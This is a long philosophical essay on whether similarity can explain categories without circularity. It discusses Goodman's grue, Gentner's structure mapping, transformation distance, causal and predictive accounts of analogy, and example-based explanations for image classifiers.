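These rules do not depend on what the relations mean. Suppose someone hears that heat is like water, and knows that a vessel of water may have a lid and that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. She pairs water with heat, the vessel with a house and the lid with the roof. The fact about the puncture is more useful, since it suggests why a house loses heat. Gentner could have added a rule that favours causes, but she wanted the rules to work without any appeal to content. They still select the fact about the puncture, because "causes" connects several statements into one system, while the fact about the lid is not connected to the others.

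Gentner and Markman (1997) extended the theory to ordinary similarity in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*. They argued that people align two descriptions in the same way whether they are drawing an analogy or judging how alike two things are. In ordinary similarity, both attributes and relations match. Some evidence suggests that relations often count for more than attributes. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, reports asking 19 people whether a blacksmith repairing a horseshoe is more like a blacksmith having lunch or an electrician repairing a heater. Fifteen chose the electrician.

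### When two relations count as the same

Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that researchers generally agree that analogy involves aligning "like relations". Goodman would ask what makes two relations alike. Gravity and electric force are different forces, and the table puts "attracts" in both columns only because somebody has already classified both as attraction. If the descriptions had used two unrelated terms, "gravitationally attracts" for the sun and "electrically attracts" for the nucleus, the relation would not have matched.

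Gentner assumed that matching relations are identical because, if they only had to be similar, we would need to explain their similarity by the similarity of their components, and so on without end. Her theory explains why two systems are similar by the relations they share, but it doesn't explain what makes a relation in one system the same as a relation in the other.

Whether this is circular depends on what is being explained. Suppose a teacher wants to explain why Rutherford's atom belongs with the solar system in the category of central-force systems, in which bodies circle a centre that attracts them. She can tell that two charged bodies attract each other by watching them accelerate towards each other, without knowing anything about atoms or orbits. "Attracts" is therefore weakly independent of the category she is explaining. Her reasoning would be circular only if she used the analogy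 to explain why gravity and electric force are both kinds of attraction.

Gentner and her collaborators later relaxed the demand for identical relations. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) describes a technique that lets two different relations match if they are close together in a taxonomy and matching them improves the comparison as a whole. The gravitational and electrical terms could then match as two kinds of attraction, but the taxonomy is a prior classification. Forbus and colleagues prefer to rewrite the descriptions so that the relations are identical. "Fred is louder than Gina" doesn't match "Bruno is bigger than Peewee", but "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's" does match "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's". The match needs only the relation "greater than", which applies to almost anything we can order.

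People may need help to redescribe things this way. Forbus and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-olds at first did no better than chance at matching a black-grey-black pattern with a big-little-big one. They saw the match after intensive practice with one dimension at a time, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. The children who learned the words seem to have acquired a category before they saw the similarity.

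How we write a description also determines what counts as its structure. Gentner acknowledges in a footnote that we can logically replace any relation with an attribute. Instead of saying that the sun attracts the planets, we could say that the solar system is gravity-bound, and her first rule would then discard the fact. The same difficulty arose with the people whose vocabulary included "matched", where different things came out similar although the facts were the same. Gentner answers that the description should follow how people think about the situation. That is reasonable for a psychologist, but it means that the structure comes from people's minds and not from logic alone.

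The father's penguin shows how much the choice of words can matter. Suppose we write that a robin beats its wings, which causes it to fly through the air, and that feathers cover its body. We describe a bat the same way, except that fur covers its body. The rules pair feathers with fur because each covers an animal, so the bat matches the robin in every relation. The penguin matches less well, because beating its wings causes it to swim through the water, and "swims through" is a different relation from "flies through". If we write "moves through" in all three descriptions, the penguin matches as well as the bat. Structure alone never puts the penguin ahead of the bat. To do that, we have to count the attributes of feathers, and somebody has to decide which attributes to list.

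### Descriptions written by hand

In 1989 Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner described the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that carries out these comparisons. It takes two lists of statements, the base and the target, and proposes a pairing wherever the same relation occurs in both. It then discards combinations that pair one object with two others, and assembles the rest into the largest consistent systems it can find. If a statement in the base connects to such a system but has no counterpart in the target, the program adds the counterpart as a guess.

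Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that researchers write these lists by hand. *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* (Morrison and Dietrich, 1995) summarizes their objection as an accusation that the program has "20-20 hindsight", since nobody could know which facts to include, and in what form, without already knowing the analogy. Chalmers and his colleagues made the same complaint about BACON, which was supposed to have rediscovered one of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although its programmers had given it precisely the data it needed.

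Desai (1997), in a paper also called *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, illustrates the objection with a cup of coffee. To compare the flow of heat with the flow of water, the program needs a description in which heat is an object that moves from the coffee to an ice cube. But if we compare coffee with a drug, heat should be an attribute of the coffee that the program can ignore. Somebody has to choose between these descriptions before the program starts.

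This is a charge of evidential circularity. If a researcher describes heat as something that flows because she already thinks it is like water, the program's success is not evidence that heat is like water. Heat and water may still share that structure, and she may be able to show this in another way.

Morrison and Dietrich reply that the theory concerns how people understand an analogy, not how they discover one. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system already knows something about both, so it is fair to give the program a description of each. Desai answers that this still leaves out most of what understanding an analogy involves. "Life is a journey" and "life is like a box of chocolates" depend on different facts about life, and a listener has to pick out the right ones.

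Forbus and colleagues reply that their descriptions usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, which their program has to reject. They say the objection also applies to Copycat, a program their critics preferred. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?" It builds its own descriptions of the strings, but its designers decided by hand which concepts could match and how readily.

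Their best reply is Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which uses the Structure-Mapping Engine as a component. In one test it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no concept of heat flow, so it could not explain the changes. It retrieved a case in which liquid flows between two places until their pressures are equal, matched pressure with temperature, and proposed a new process in which something flows from the brick to the water. It then ran a simulation to check whether this process would produce the observed temperatures. The example involved 88 relations among 11 objects, whereas a typical Copycat puzzle involved 15 relations among nine.

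The description of the brick did not include heat flow, so its author had not written in the answer. The simulation also provided a reason to accept the explanation besides the match. But the programmers had supplied a vocabulary in which temperature and pressure are quantities that rise, fall and become equal, and an index that sorted stored cases by their behaviour. Neither includes heat flow, so the criterion is weakly independent of what the program was explaining. It is not strongly independent, because the program could not have found the analogy without classifications that people had already made. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) have since extended the Structure-Mapping Engine to handle much larger descriptions. This answers the complaint that the descriptions are tiny and tailored, but larger descriptions still need a vocabulary.

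### Transformation distance

Hahn, Chater and Richardson (2003), in *Similarity as transformation*, suggest that two things are similar if a description of one is easy to turn into a description of the other. They measure similarity by how complicated the change is, rather than by shared parts.

They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string of symbols x. A string of a billion 1s is simple because a very short program can print it. The text of *Hamlet* is far shorter but more complex. A random string is the most complex for its length, since no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it.

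The distance from A to B is K(B|A), the length of the shortest program that produces B given A as input. If A is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 and B is 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9, the program only has to add 1 to each number. If B is 3 5 7 9 11 13 15 17, it has to double each number and then add 1, so this string is less similar to A. If the strings have nothing in common, the program has to build B from scratch.

K(B|A), the length of the shortest program that turns A into B, can differ from K(A|B). For example, a short program can erase a long string, but recovering that string from an empty one may take a long program. Mathematicians often use the larger of the two numbers, and may divide it by the complexity of the strings so that complicated strings don't count as dissimilar merely because they are complicated.

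This definition doesn't refer to birds or any other category, and it applies to anything we can describe with symbols. It is therefore the most promising candidate so far for a strongly independent criterion.

### Dots, drawings and Lego

Hahn and colleagues tested the general idea by counting transformations, which they treated as a rough substitute for the length of the shortest program. In their first experiment, 35 students rated the similarity of 56 pairs of rows of black and white dots on a scale from 1 to 7. Shifting the row, reflecting it, swapping black and white, inserting dots and deleting dots each counted as one transformation. Sixteen pairs were one transformation apart, 16 were two apart, 16 were three apart and eight had no simple connection.

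The more transformations separated two rows, the less similar people found them. The rank correlation was −0.69, where −1 would mean that the ratings always fell as the number of transformations rose. A simple feature model, which lined up the rows and counted the dots that differed, reached only −0.28. If a row alternates between black and white, shifting it by one place is a single transformation but changes the colour at every position. The number of transformations correlated significantly with the ratings of 25 of the 35 students, while the number of mismatched dots did so for only eight.

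In the second experiment, 21 students compared 60 drawings of geometric shapes with the originals from which the researchers had made them, using between one and five changes such as rotating, stretching or filling in. The correlation was −0.89. The third used 42 arrangements of Lego bricks, 40 of them between one and six changes from a target arrangement, and the correlation was −0.76. (The paper gives the number of participants in this experiment as 27, but later says that all 35 showed the effect.)

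The researchers set the number of transformations for each pair before anyone gave a rating, so they could not adjust the numbers to fit the ratings. This makes the measure weakly independent of the ratings it predicts. But they admit that they made an educated guess about which transformations matter to people, and that they had no independent way to tell how complex each one is, so they counted them all equally. For example, stretching a whole Lego structure counted as one change, though it could have counted as three, one for each brick.

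A reviewer objected that the transformations in these experiments were extremely noticeable, and said the researchers should test cases where they are not. Hahn and colleagues answered that the pairs with no clear transformation received the lowest ratings, as they had predicted. This is weak support because, as they acknowledge, rival theories would also predict low ratings for pairs with nothing in common. The experiments show that people's judgements of similarity reflect more than a count of mismatched parts, but not which operations should count as simple.

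### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Suppose our basic operations on numbers are adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling and halving. Other people also have doubling and halving, but instead of adding and subtracting 1 they have "dubbing", which doubles a number and then adds 1, and its reverse.

| Turning 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 into | Our operations | Their operations |
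|---|---|---|
| 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | add 1 | halve, then dub |
| 3 5 7 9 11 13 15 17 | double, then add 1 | dub |

Halving 8 gives 4, and dubbing 4 gives 9, so they get from 8 to 9 in two steps, while we do it in one. Each group can express everything the other can, but they disagree about which string is closer to the original. As with "green" and "grue", each group can define the other's basic operation in terms of its own and complain that the other's operation is a contrived combination.

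The invariance theorem limits this disagreement. In any universal programming language, meaning one in which we can write any program, we can write a translator that runs programs from another language. If the translator is c bits long, anything that takes n bits in the other language takes at most n + c bits in ours. Since c depends on the two languages but not on the things we are comparing, changing the language never alters a distance by more than a constant.

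Hahn and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why it doesn't matter that real programming languages have nothing to do with the mind. But the theorem's constant may be larger than all the distances we care about. Suppose translating between two languages can add up to 1,000 bits in either direction, and that in our language a penguin's description is 200 bits from a robin's and 600 from a bat's. Under the theorem, the distances in the other language could be 1,200 bits for the robin and 100 for the bat. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the two distances differ by more than 2,000 bits.

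We can even design a language to give whatever result we like. We can put a 1 in front of every program in any universal language, and let the single symbol 0 be a program that turns the description of a penguin into the description of a brick. The new language can still run every program, and every other distance grows by at most one bit, but the penguin is now only one bit from the brick. The theorem remains true because a translator back to the old language would need to contain instructions for getting from the penguin to the brick.

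We can reject this language as artificial and require one with simple instructions only if "simple" means something other than having a short program, because program length depends on the language. Transformation distance is therefore not strongly independent unless we can justify one language without relying on a prior view of which changes are simple.

Hahn and colleagues would look to psychology for the right language. They say that a full theory must specify how the mind represents things, which transformations it can use and how well it can find short ones. If researchers can learn this from how people see dots and drawings, they can use it to explain a new category without circularity. But the measure would describe human minds, much like Quine's innate spacing of qualities, and would give no special support to the claim that penguins really belong with robins.

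The choice of language matters less when descriptions are very long, because the constant stays the same while the differences between distances may grow. Computer scientists have used measures of this kind to compare DNA sequences, though they have to estimate the distances because no program can calculate K for every string. A biologist could use such a measure to find out whether a penguin's DNA is closer to a robin's or a bat's, without first deciding which of these animals are birds. But she would choose to compare their DNA, rather than their songs or the way they move, because of what biologists have discovered about inheritance.

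## Choosing the relevant respects by cause, theory and predictive success

The biologist compares DNA because parents pass it on to their offspring, so she uses a fact about causes to decide which respect counts. Perhaps people generally choose respects by relying on something other than similarity, whether causes, background theories (as Murphy and Medin held) or a record of successful prediction. If so, Goodman was right that similarity is not enough by itself, but what we add to it need not come from the category we want to explain.

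The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes a case in which causes matter more than the amount of shared structure. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica is more like Mars today than ancient Mars. A method that scores analogies by how much structure they share, as Gentner's does, therefore gives more support to the hypothesis that Mars has life now than to the hypothesis that it had life then. But freezing temperatures tend to prevent life, so life is more likely to have existed on ancient Mars than to exist there today.

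### Hesse's two kinds of relation

The philosopher Mary Hesse made causes part of her account of analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She presented an analogy as a table, with one column for the familiar case and another for the case we want to learn about. In one example, she asked when we could argue from the presence of humans on the earth to their presence on the moon. We might fill in her table like this:

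| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| has air | has no air |
| has people | ? |

Horizontal relations, across the rows, are likenesses and differences. Vertical relations, down a column, connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. People on earth depend on its air, but its spherical shape does little to explain why they are there. The moon shares the earth's shape but lacks its air, which matters far more, so the argument that people live on the moon is weak.

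Hesse added that the argument is stronger for Venus, since Venus is more similar to the earth. Here she seems to fall back on overall similarity, which is risky. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, so its similarity to the earth in size gives us no reason to expect people there.

Hesse required three things of a good argument from analogy. The two cases must share some observable features. In the familiar case, those features must be causally related to the feature we want to infer in the other case. And the known differences must not include anything essential to the familiar case.

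Hesse's demand for observable likenesses helps avoid circularity. People noticed that echoes resemble reflections long before they had detailed theories of sound or light, so they could use this likeness as evidence for such a theory without assuming it. She contrasted this with the analogy between a father and the state. Suppose someone argues that citizens should obey the state because it is like a father. If the only likeness he can offer is that both are owed obedience, he has assumed his conclusion.

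Paul Bartha, who developed a more elaborate successor to Hesse's theory, challenged this demand. Nappo defends it, according to *New Directions in Analogical Reasoning*, a workshop announcement on PhilEvents. In his view, we must recognise the similarities as genuine before the argument and independently of it, which amounts to weak independence. But requiring the similarities to be observable as well is too strict, because mathematicians often argue from analogies between things that share no observable features in Hesse's sense.

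Mathematics has no causes, so Hesse's causal requirement rules out mathematical analogies. Bartha proposed that we instead look for any clear connection between the features we know and the one we infer, and then ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case. This doesn't require us to decide how similar the two cases are overall. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, we look at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and the area is ab. The product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the rectangle with the largest area is a square. For a box with sides a, b and c, the surface area fixes ab + bc + ca, and the product of these three terms is (abc)², the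 square of the volume. A product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is also largest when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume is a cube.

Some good analogies about the physical world also don't depend on a known causal connection. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and a sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attract the fluid, and he proposed an experiment to find out whether they attract lightning too. He had noticed that the twelve properties and this attraction occurred together, but he could not say how any of the properties might cause the attraction.

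### Norton and the mountains of the moon

A causal connection doesn't guarantee a good analogy either. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, lists several analogies that failed despite having one. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists inferred that light waves must too. They called this medium the ether, but the idea lost support after Einstein's theory of relativity. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid does, which suggested that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other.

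Norton concludes that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good inference depends on a particular fact about the things in question, which he calls the fact of the analogy. Scientists have to establish this fact by investigation, and they can state it without mentioning similarity.

Norton's main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and eventually join the bright part. He observed that on earth the rising sun lights the mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow. In Norton's reconstruction, Galileo's inference depends on the fact that the moving dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, although he appears to reason from a similarity between the earth and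 the moon.

Galileo used the same fact to calculate the height of the moon's mountains. Some peaks lit up when they were still a twentieth of the moon's diameter away from the edge of the light. He took the moon's radius to be about 1,000 miles, so such a peak was 100 miles from the edge. A ray that just grazes the surface at the edge makes a right angle with the radius. The distance from the moon's centre to the peak is √(1000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles, which puts the peak about five miles above the surface, though Galileo gave the height as more than four. Nothing in the calculation depends on the earth's mountains. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have mentioned a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face.

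Galileo inferred from the way the patches on the moon moved that they were shadows, so he decided that shadows were the relevant respect without assuming that the moon has mountains. The inference was still risky, because something else might have produced the same pattern. Galileo suggested that a dense vapour might surround the moon and affect how we see it, and he had to assume that it wasn't bending the light to create the bright points.

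Engineers treat some analogies as facts that they can measure. A fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls by friction and may also lose heat to them. The Reynolds analogy relates the two by the equation f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St measures the heat transfer. If f is 0.02, for example, St should be 0.0025. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Experiments have shown that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but wrong for turbulent liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly. Norton notes that engineers tested how good the analogy was by measurement, rather than by weighing up likenesses and differences.

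The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's account works only when we can identify the underlying fact before we draw the analogy. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks to explain why each element emits only certain colours of light. They wanted to know whether atoms and tuning forks obey a common law, so they could not use such a law to justify the comparison. They turned out to be wrong. Norton's account explains what would have made their analogy good, but it offers little guidance to someone who has to judge the analogy in advance.

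### Boyd's clusters of properties

Norton's facts license one inference at a time, while a category such as "bird" supports many. To explain how a category can do this, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed from the late 1980s that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. He called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Birds tend to have feathers, beaks, wishbones and lungs through which air passes in one direction. A member of a kind need not have the whole cluster, so a bird may lack any of these and still be a bird. The properties go together because birds inherited them from common ancestors and because the properties develop together in the egg.

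Boyd's theory gives the father a better reason to choose feathers over flight. Among living animals, feathers are a good guide to beaks, wishbones and other shared traits, and common descent explains why. Flight is a poor guide because bats and insects evolved it independently of birds. Someone could discover how good a guide each trait is by surveying animals she had not yet sorted into birds and mammals, so the father's reason doesn't depend on the claim that penguins are birds.

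The theory still leaves some choices open. A mallard drake has a glossy green head, while the female is mottled brown. The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that Boyd's emphasis on shared properties fits badly with species whose members differ systematically in this way. A defender can answer that the causal process produces both forms, so we should describe the cluster as including both. But then the process unites the birds, rather than any likeness between them.

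Carl Craver raised a more troublesome question in 2009. If each kind corresponds to one causal process, when do two processes count as the same? Pneumonia, for instance, may result from a bacterium or a virus. It is one disease if we treat infection of the lungs as a single process, but several if we distinguish between kinds of microbe. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics has good reason to distinguish bacteria from viruses, since antibiotics don't work against viruses. Her reason is independent of the word "pneumonia", but it depends on her goal as well as on the causes.

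### What similarity explains once we know the cause

Medicine also shows how the role of similarity changes as knowledge grows. Hampton describes how doctors first identify a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that helps them predict how patients will fare. Some patients are borderline cases because they only partly resemble the typical patient. If researchers then discover the infection or malfunction responsible, they can usually replace the syndrome with a disease that has its own tests. The patients and their symptoms have not changed, but a borderline patient is now one whose test results are unclear. Doctors are now unsure what is wrong with her, rather than how to apply the category.

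In such a case, the cause explains why the patient is ill, and her similarity to other patients does not. The similarity was still useful, because it led researchers to look for a common cause. Similarity also guided research in 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs for relieving spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then, researchers had observed this only with morphine, which has a similar chemical structure. The resemblance led Schaumann to guess that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on humans confirmed it. We now know that both drugs act on the same receptors in the nervous system. This, rather than the resemblance, explains the pain relief, and it also explains why the resemblance was a good clue.

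The explanation still relies on similarity. The two molecules differ, but they act on the same receptors because certain parts of their structure are alike. As Goodman would expect, we can describe that likeness in chemical terms without the word "similar". This doesn't make the explanation circular, because chemists can study how a molecule binds to a receptor without first classifying it as a painkiller.

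However, an account that selects respects by their causes has not yet answered Goodman's puzzle about grue. Pharmacologists know that these receptors matter because they have tested many animals and people, and they expect the next patient to respond in the same way. But their evidence equally fits the hypothesis that the drug relieves pain in patients treated before some future date and causes it in everyone treated afterwards. To learn about causes from past cases, they must already be able to tell which predicates are projectible.

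### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was to look at the history of our predictions. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another that applies to the same things, to extend what they have observed to new cases. If two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about unexamined cases, and one uses a much better entrenched predicate, we should keep that hypothesis and reject the other. Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because "green" is much better entrenched.

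Predictive success before the date t gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because predictions using "grue" would have been just as successful. Goodman therefore counted the predictions people had actually made with each word, not the ones that would have come true.

Entrenchment doesn't protect a predicate from contrary evidence. People had classed certain green stones together as jade for centuries before the chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that jade is two different minerals. Anyone who predicts the composition of one piece of jade from that of another will often be wrong, however well entrenched the word is. Goodman's rule applies only to hypotheses that the evidence has not refuted.

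Entrenchment is a weakly independent criterion, because a historian could count how often people had used each predicate without having any opinion about which ones are projectible. The count may explain why we expect emeralds to be green after t, but it gives no reason to think that they will be. Goodman asked how the right predicates had come to be the entrenched ones, and answered that they are right because they are entrenched. By that reasoning, a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would be right to expect blue emeralds after t. At least one of the two predictions, theirs or ours, will be wrong, and neither community could have learned which from its history of predictions. Quine tried to supply the missing reason by appealing to natural selection, but that appeal also relied on induction.

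### Learning ducks, geese and swans

If we cannot find an independent starting point, perhaps we can do without one. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, described in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974) how a child could learn categories without definitions. A boy called Johnny walks through a zoo with his father, who points out a swan. Johnny soon calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him that it is a goose. After more attempts and corrections, Johnny can recognise ducks, geese and swans as well as his father can.

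Kuhn argued that Johnny has learned to see the birds as similar and different in new ways, without learning a rule that lists the relevant respects. Suppose his walk goes as follows.

| Colour | Neck | Johnny's guess | Father's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | long | none | swan |
| white | medium | swan | goose |
| grey | medium | goose | goose |
| white | short | goose | duck |

After the first bird, Johnny can't tell whether its colour or its neck made it a swan. He learns from the second bird that being white isn't enough. By the fourth, he has seen a white member of each of the three categories, so he has good reason to give colour less weight and the neck more.

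Hanne Andersen argued in 2000 that learning contrasting categories together limits what each one includes, so that a thing doesn't count as a swan merely because it resembles one in some respect. Johnny learns what swans look like while also learning what geese and ducks look like. A white goose resembles a swan, but he excludes it because it resembles other geese more in the respects that distinguish geese from swans.

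This excludes respects that all the birds share, such as having a beak or weighing less than a tonne, but it is less effective against contrived ones. For example, Johnny's corrections also fit the rule that swans are birds with long necks until tomorrow and birds with short necks from then on. He doesn't consider that rule, presumably because he already finds two long-necked birds more alike than a long-necked and a short-necked one, whatever the day. Correction can only adjust a sense of similarity he already has. His father also relied on such a sense when he chose to contrast swans with geese rather than teapots, because he already regarded swans and geese as waterfowl.

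This account is also circular, since the father decides which guesses are correct by using the categories that Johnny is learning. That doesn't undermine it as an explanation of how Johnny learned them, because Johnny doesn't need to know what a goose is before his father corrects him, and his guess can turn out to be wrong by a standard other than his own. But the corrections show only whether Johnny agrees with his father, and he would learn his father's categories just as well if they were arbitrary.

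### Rules and judgements that correct each other

Goodman thought something similar holds for adults who have nobody to correct them. In a 1947 letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he wrote that he could not define projectibility but could usually say whether a given predicate was projectible. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he explained how to use such judgements. We try to state a general rule that fits the inferences we accept. We change the rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. He admitted that this was circular but called the circle virtuous. Philosophers later named the method reflective equilibrium.

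Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that bad reasoning can pass this test. Many gamblers believe that if a coin has come up heads several times in a row, tails is more likely next time. They accept both the general rule and the particular inferences that follow from it, so the two agree. One nineteenth-century logic textbook even taught the rule as a principle. But the rule fails when we record a large number of tosses, because tails is no more frequent after a run of heads than at any other time.

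Hampton describes a similar process for categories. We begin by grouping things on dimensions that our biology and culture provide. To get neater or more useful groups, we then adjust how much each dimension counts and may construct new ones, so the groups and the standard of similarity change together. He thinks that concepts develop in whatever direction makes them most useful, but admits that the criterion of usefulness is still unknown. This matters because if "useful" meant only that the groups become tidier, we could always succeed by giving weight to whatever separates the groups we already have.

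Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) shows how scientists have escaped such a circle in practice. Testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that is already accurate. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this by mixing known quantities of hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should settle at 50, and he found that mercury came closer to the calculated values than other liquids did. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, which nobody could check without an accurate thermometer.

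According to Chang, people made progress by using an imperfect standard to build a better one. The first standard was touch. People trusted early instruments because their readings generally rose when things felt warmer, and then used the instruments to correct touch. If you take one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, and put both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but the instrument gives a single reading. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, since each stage depends on the previous one and may still correct it.

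In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less than De Luc's. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another even if they were made differently. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, and he could reject the mercury ones without knowing the correct temperatures.

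### Predictions that can fail

Regnault's test is not enough by itself. A set of broken thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. We reject them because their readings don't rise when we move them from snow to boiling water, and we can tell by touch that the water is hotter. So mutual adjustment is more than self-agreement if it yields predictions that could turn out false and we can recognise the failure without relying on the standard under test. The gamblers' rule yields such predictions, but they turn out false.

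The classification of whales as mammals has passed a test of this kind. Zoologists once classed whales as fish because of where they live and what they look like, but reclassified them after learning that they breathe air and suckle their young. Hampton notes that we can describe this change either as biologists giving more weight to deeper features, or as whales sharing more features with mammals than with fish once we include everything we know. The second description avoids the question of weights only if the list of features is unbiased.

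Later evidence about whales didn't depend on that list. In the 1990s, DNA comparisons suggested that the closest living relatives of whales are hippopotamuses, which are even-toed hoofed mammals. Many palaeontologists doubted this because they had used fossil teeth to trace whales to a different group. If the geneticists were right, early whales that still had legs might be expected to have the distinctive ankle bone of even-toed mammals, which is shaped like a double pulley. In 2001 two teams described fossil whales with that bone, though the fossils could easily have shown a different ankle. The geneticists had not used ankle bones to choose which stretches of DNA to compare, and anyone can recognise the bone's shape without deciding how to classify whales.

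We can test the father's choice of feathers in a similar way. If feathers matter because they indicate common descent, a penguin's DNA should be closer to a robin's than to a bat's, and its lungs should work like a robin's. He may have chosen feathers because he already knew that penguins are birds. That would make his choice circular, but these predictions could still have failed. The test loses its value if he responds to every failure by changing the weights, for example by saying that DNA was never a relevant respect, because his choice of respects then depends again on the answer he wanted.

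### More than one stable system

Even so, several systems of categories might survive every test anyone has carried out. Onions and garlic are relatives of the lily, but a cook has no reason to group them with lilies. The cook's categories predict what will taste good in a soup, the botanist's predict which plants have similar DNA, and both sets of predictions come true. Goodman would have seen nothing wrong in this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as holding that no system of representation is privileged.

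John Dupré argued in 1993 that such systems don't really compete, because each picks out real divisions that matter only for some purposes. That seems right about the cook and the botanist. Once we know which predictions one of them wants to make, we can test her categories against those predictions, regardless of how the other classifies onions. Accepting this reply means conceding that similarity alone doesn't determine a single correct classification, but an explanation can avoid circularity without being the only one possible.

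Other systems differ only in notation. People who use Fahrenheit and people who use Celsius make the same predictions in different numbers, so convenience is the only reason to prefer one scale to the other.

The hard case is a system that has made the same predictions as ours so far but will make different ones later, as a system based on grue does. If emeralds are still green after t, that refutes one version of the grue hypothesis, but someone can always propose a version with a later date. Independent lines of evidence don't solve the problem, because someone can add a date to the predictions about DNA and ankle bones too. A defender of mutual adjustment therefore has to say that we are entitled to keep our categories until a prediction fails, and that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to adopt it. This policy is reasonable, but grue speakers could use it to keep their own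 categories.

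## What counts as similar for a trained model

Johnny learned to tell swans from geese because his father corrected his guesses, and programmers train many image classifiers in much the same way. They collect thousands of photographs that people have labelled with words like "cat" or "dog", and adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. These adjustments also change which photographs have similar representations inside the model. Some software uses this similarity to explain the model's outputs. When the model outputs "cat" for a new photograph, the software displays the training photograph with the most similar representation, and its label.

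### Finding the nearest example

An image classifier is usually a neural network, which processes a photograph in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list from the last layer before the output often serves as the photograph's embedding. Software makes a nearest-example explanation in three steps.

1. Compute the embedding of the new photograph.
2. Score every training photograph with a relevance metric, a formula that compares its embedding with the new one.
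3. Display the training photograph with the best score.

One common metric is straight-line distance. Another is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in two embeddings and adds the results. A third is the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, so that only their directions matter. Suppose the new photograph's embedding is (2, 0) and there are three training photographs.

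| Training photograph | Embedding | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Q | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.97 | 4 |
| R | (4, 3) | 3.6 | 0.80 | 8 |

The best match is Q by distance, P by cosine and R by dot product, so even when the embeddings are fixed, somebody still has to choose which formula to use for similarity.

The software could also compare the photographs pixel by pixel, but then a black cat on a white sofa might match a black dog on a white sofa, even if the model treats them differently. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note that such comparisons describe the data and not the workings of the model. Comparing embeddings does take the model into account, but it doesn't show the viewer which respect matters. If two things are both red and round, she may think that their colour explains the output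 when the model relied on their shape. The father also left out which respect mattered when he compared the penguin to a robin. This omission is more serious because, in user studies that Poché and his colleagues cite, people generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations.

### Explaining an output and explaining a category

Asking why the model output "cat" is different from asking why the animal is a cat. A nearest example can help to answer the first question even though its similarity to the new photograph comes partly from the labels, because the labels are among the causes of the output. In the same way, the father's corrections are among the causes of Johnny's calling a bird a goose.

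The same similarity is circular when used to explain what makes the animal a cat. Training brought the photographs of cats together because people had already classed them as cats. If those people had also labelled foxes as cats, training would have brought foxes and cats together, and the software would explain its output for a new fox by displaying a cat. That would be a fair account of why the model output "cat", but it would give nobody a reason to think that a fox is a cat.

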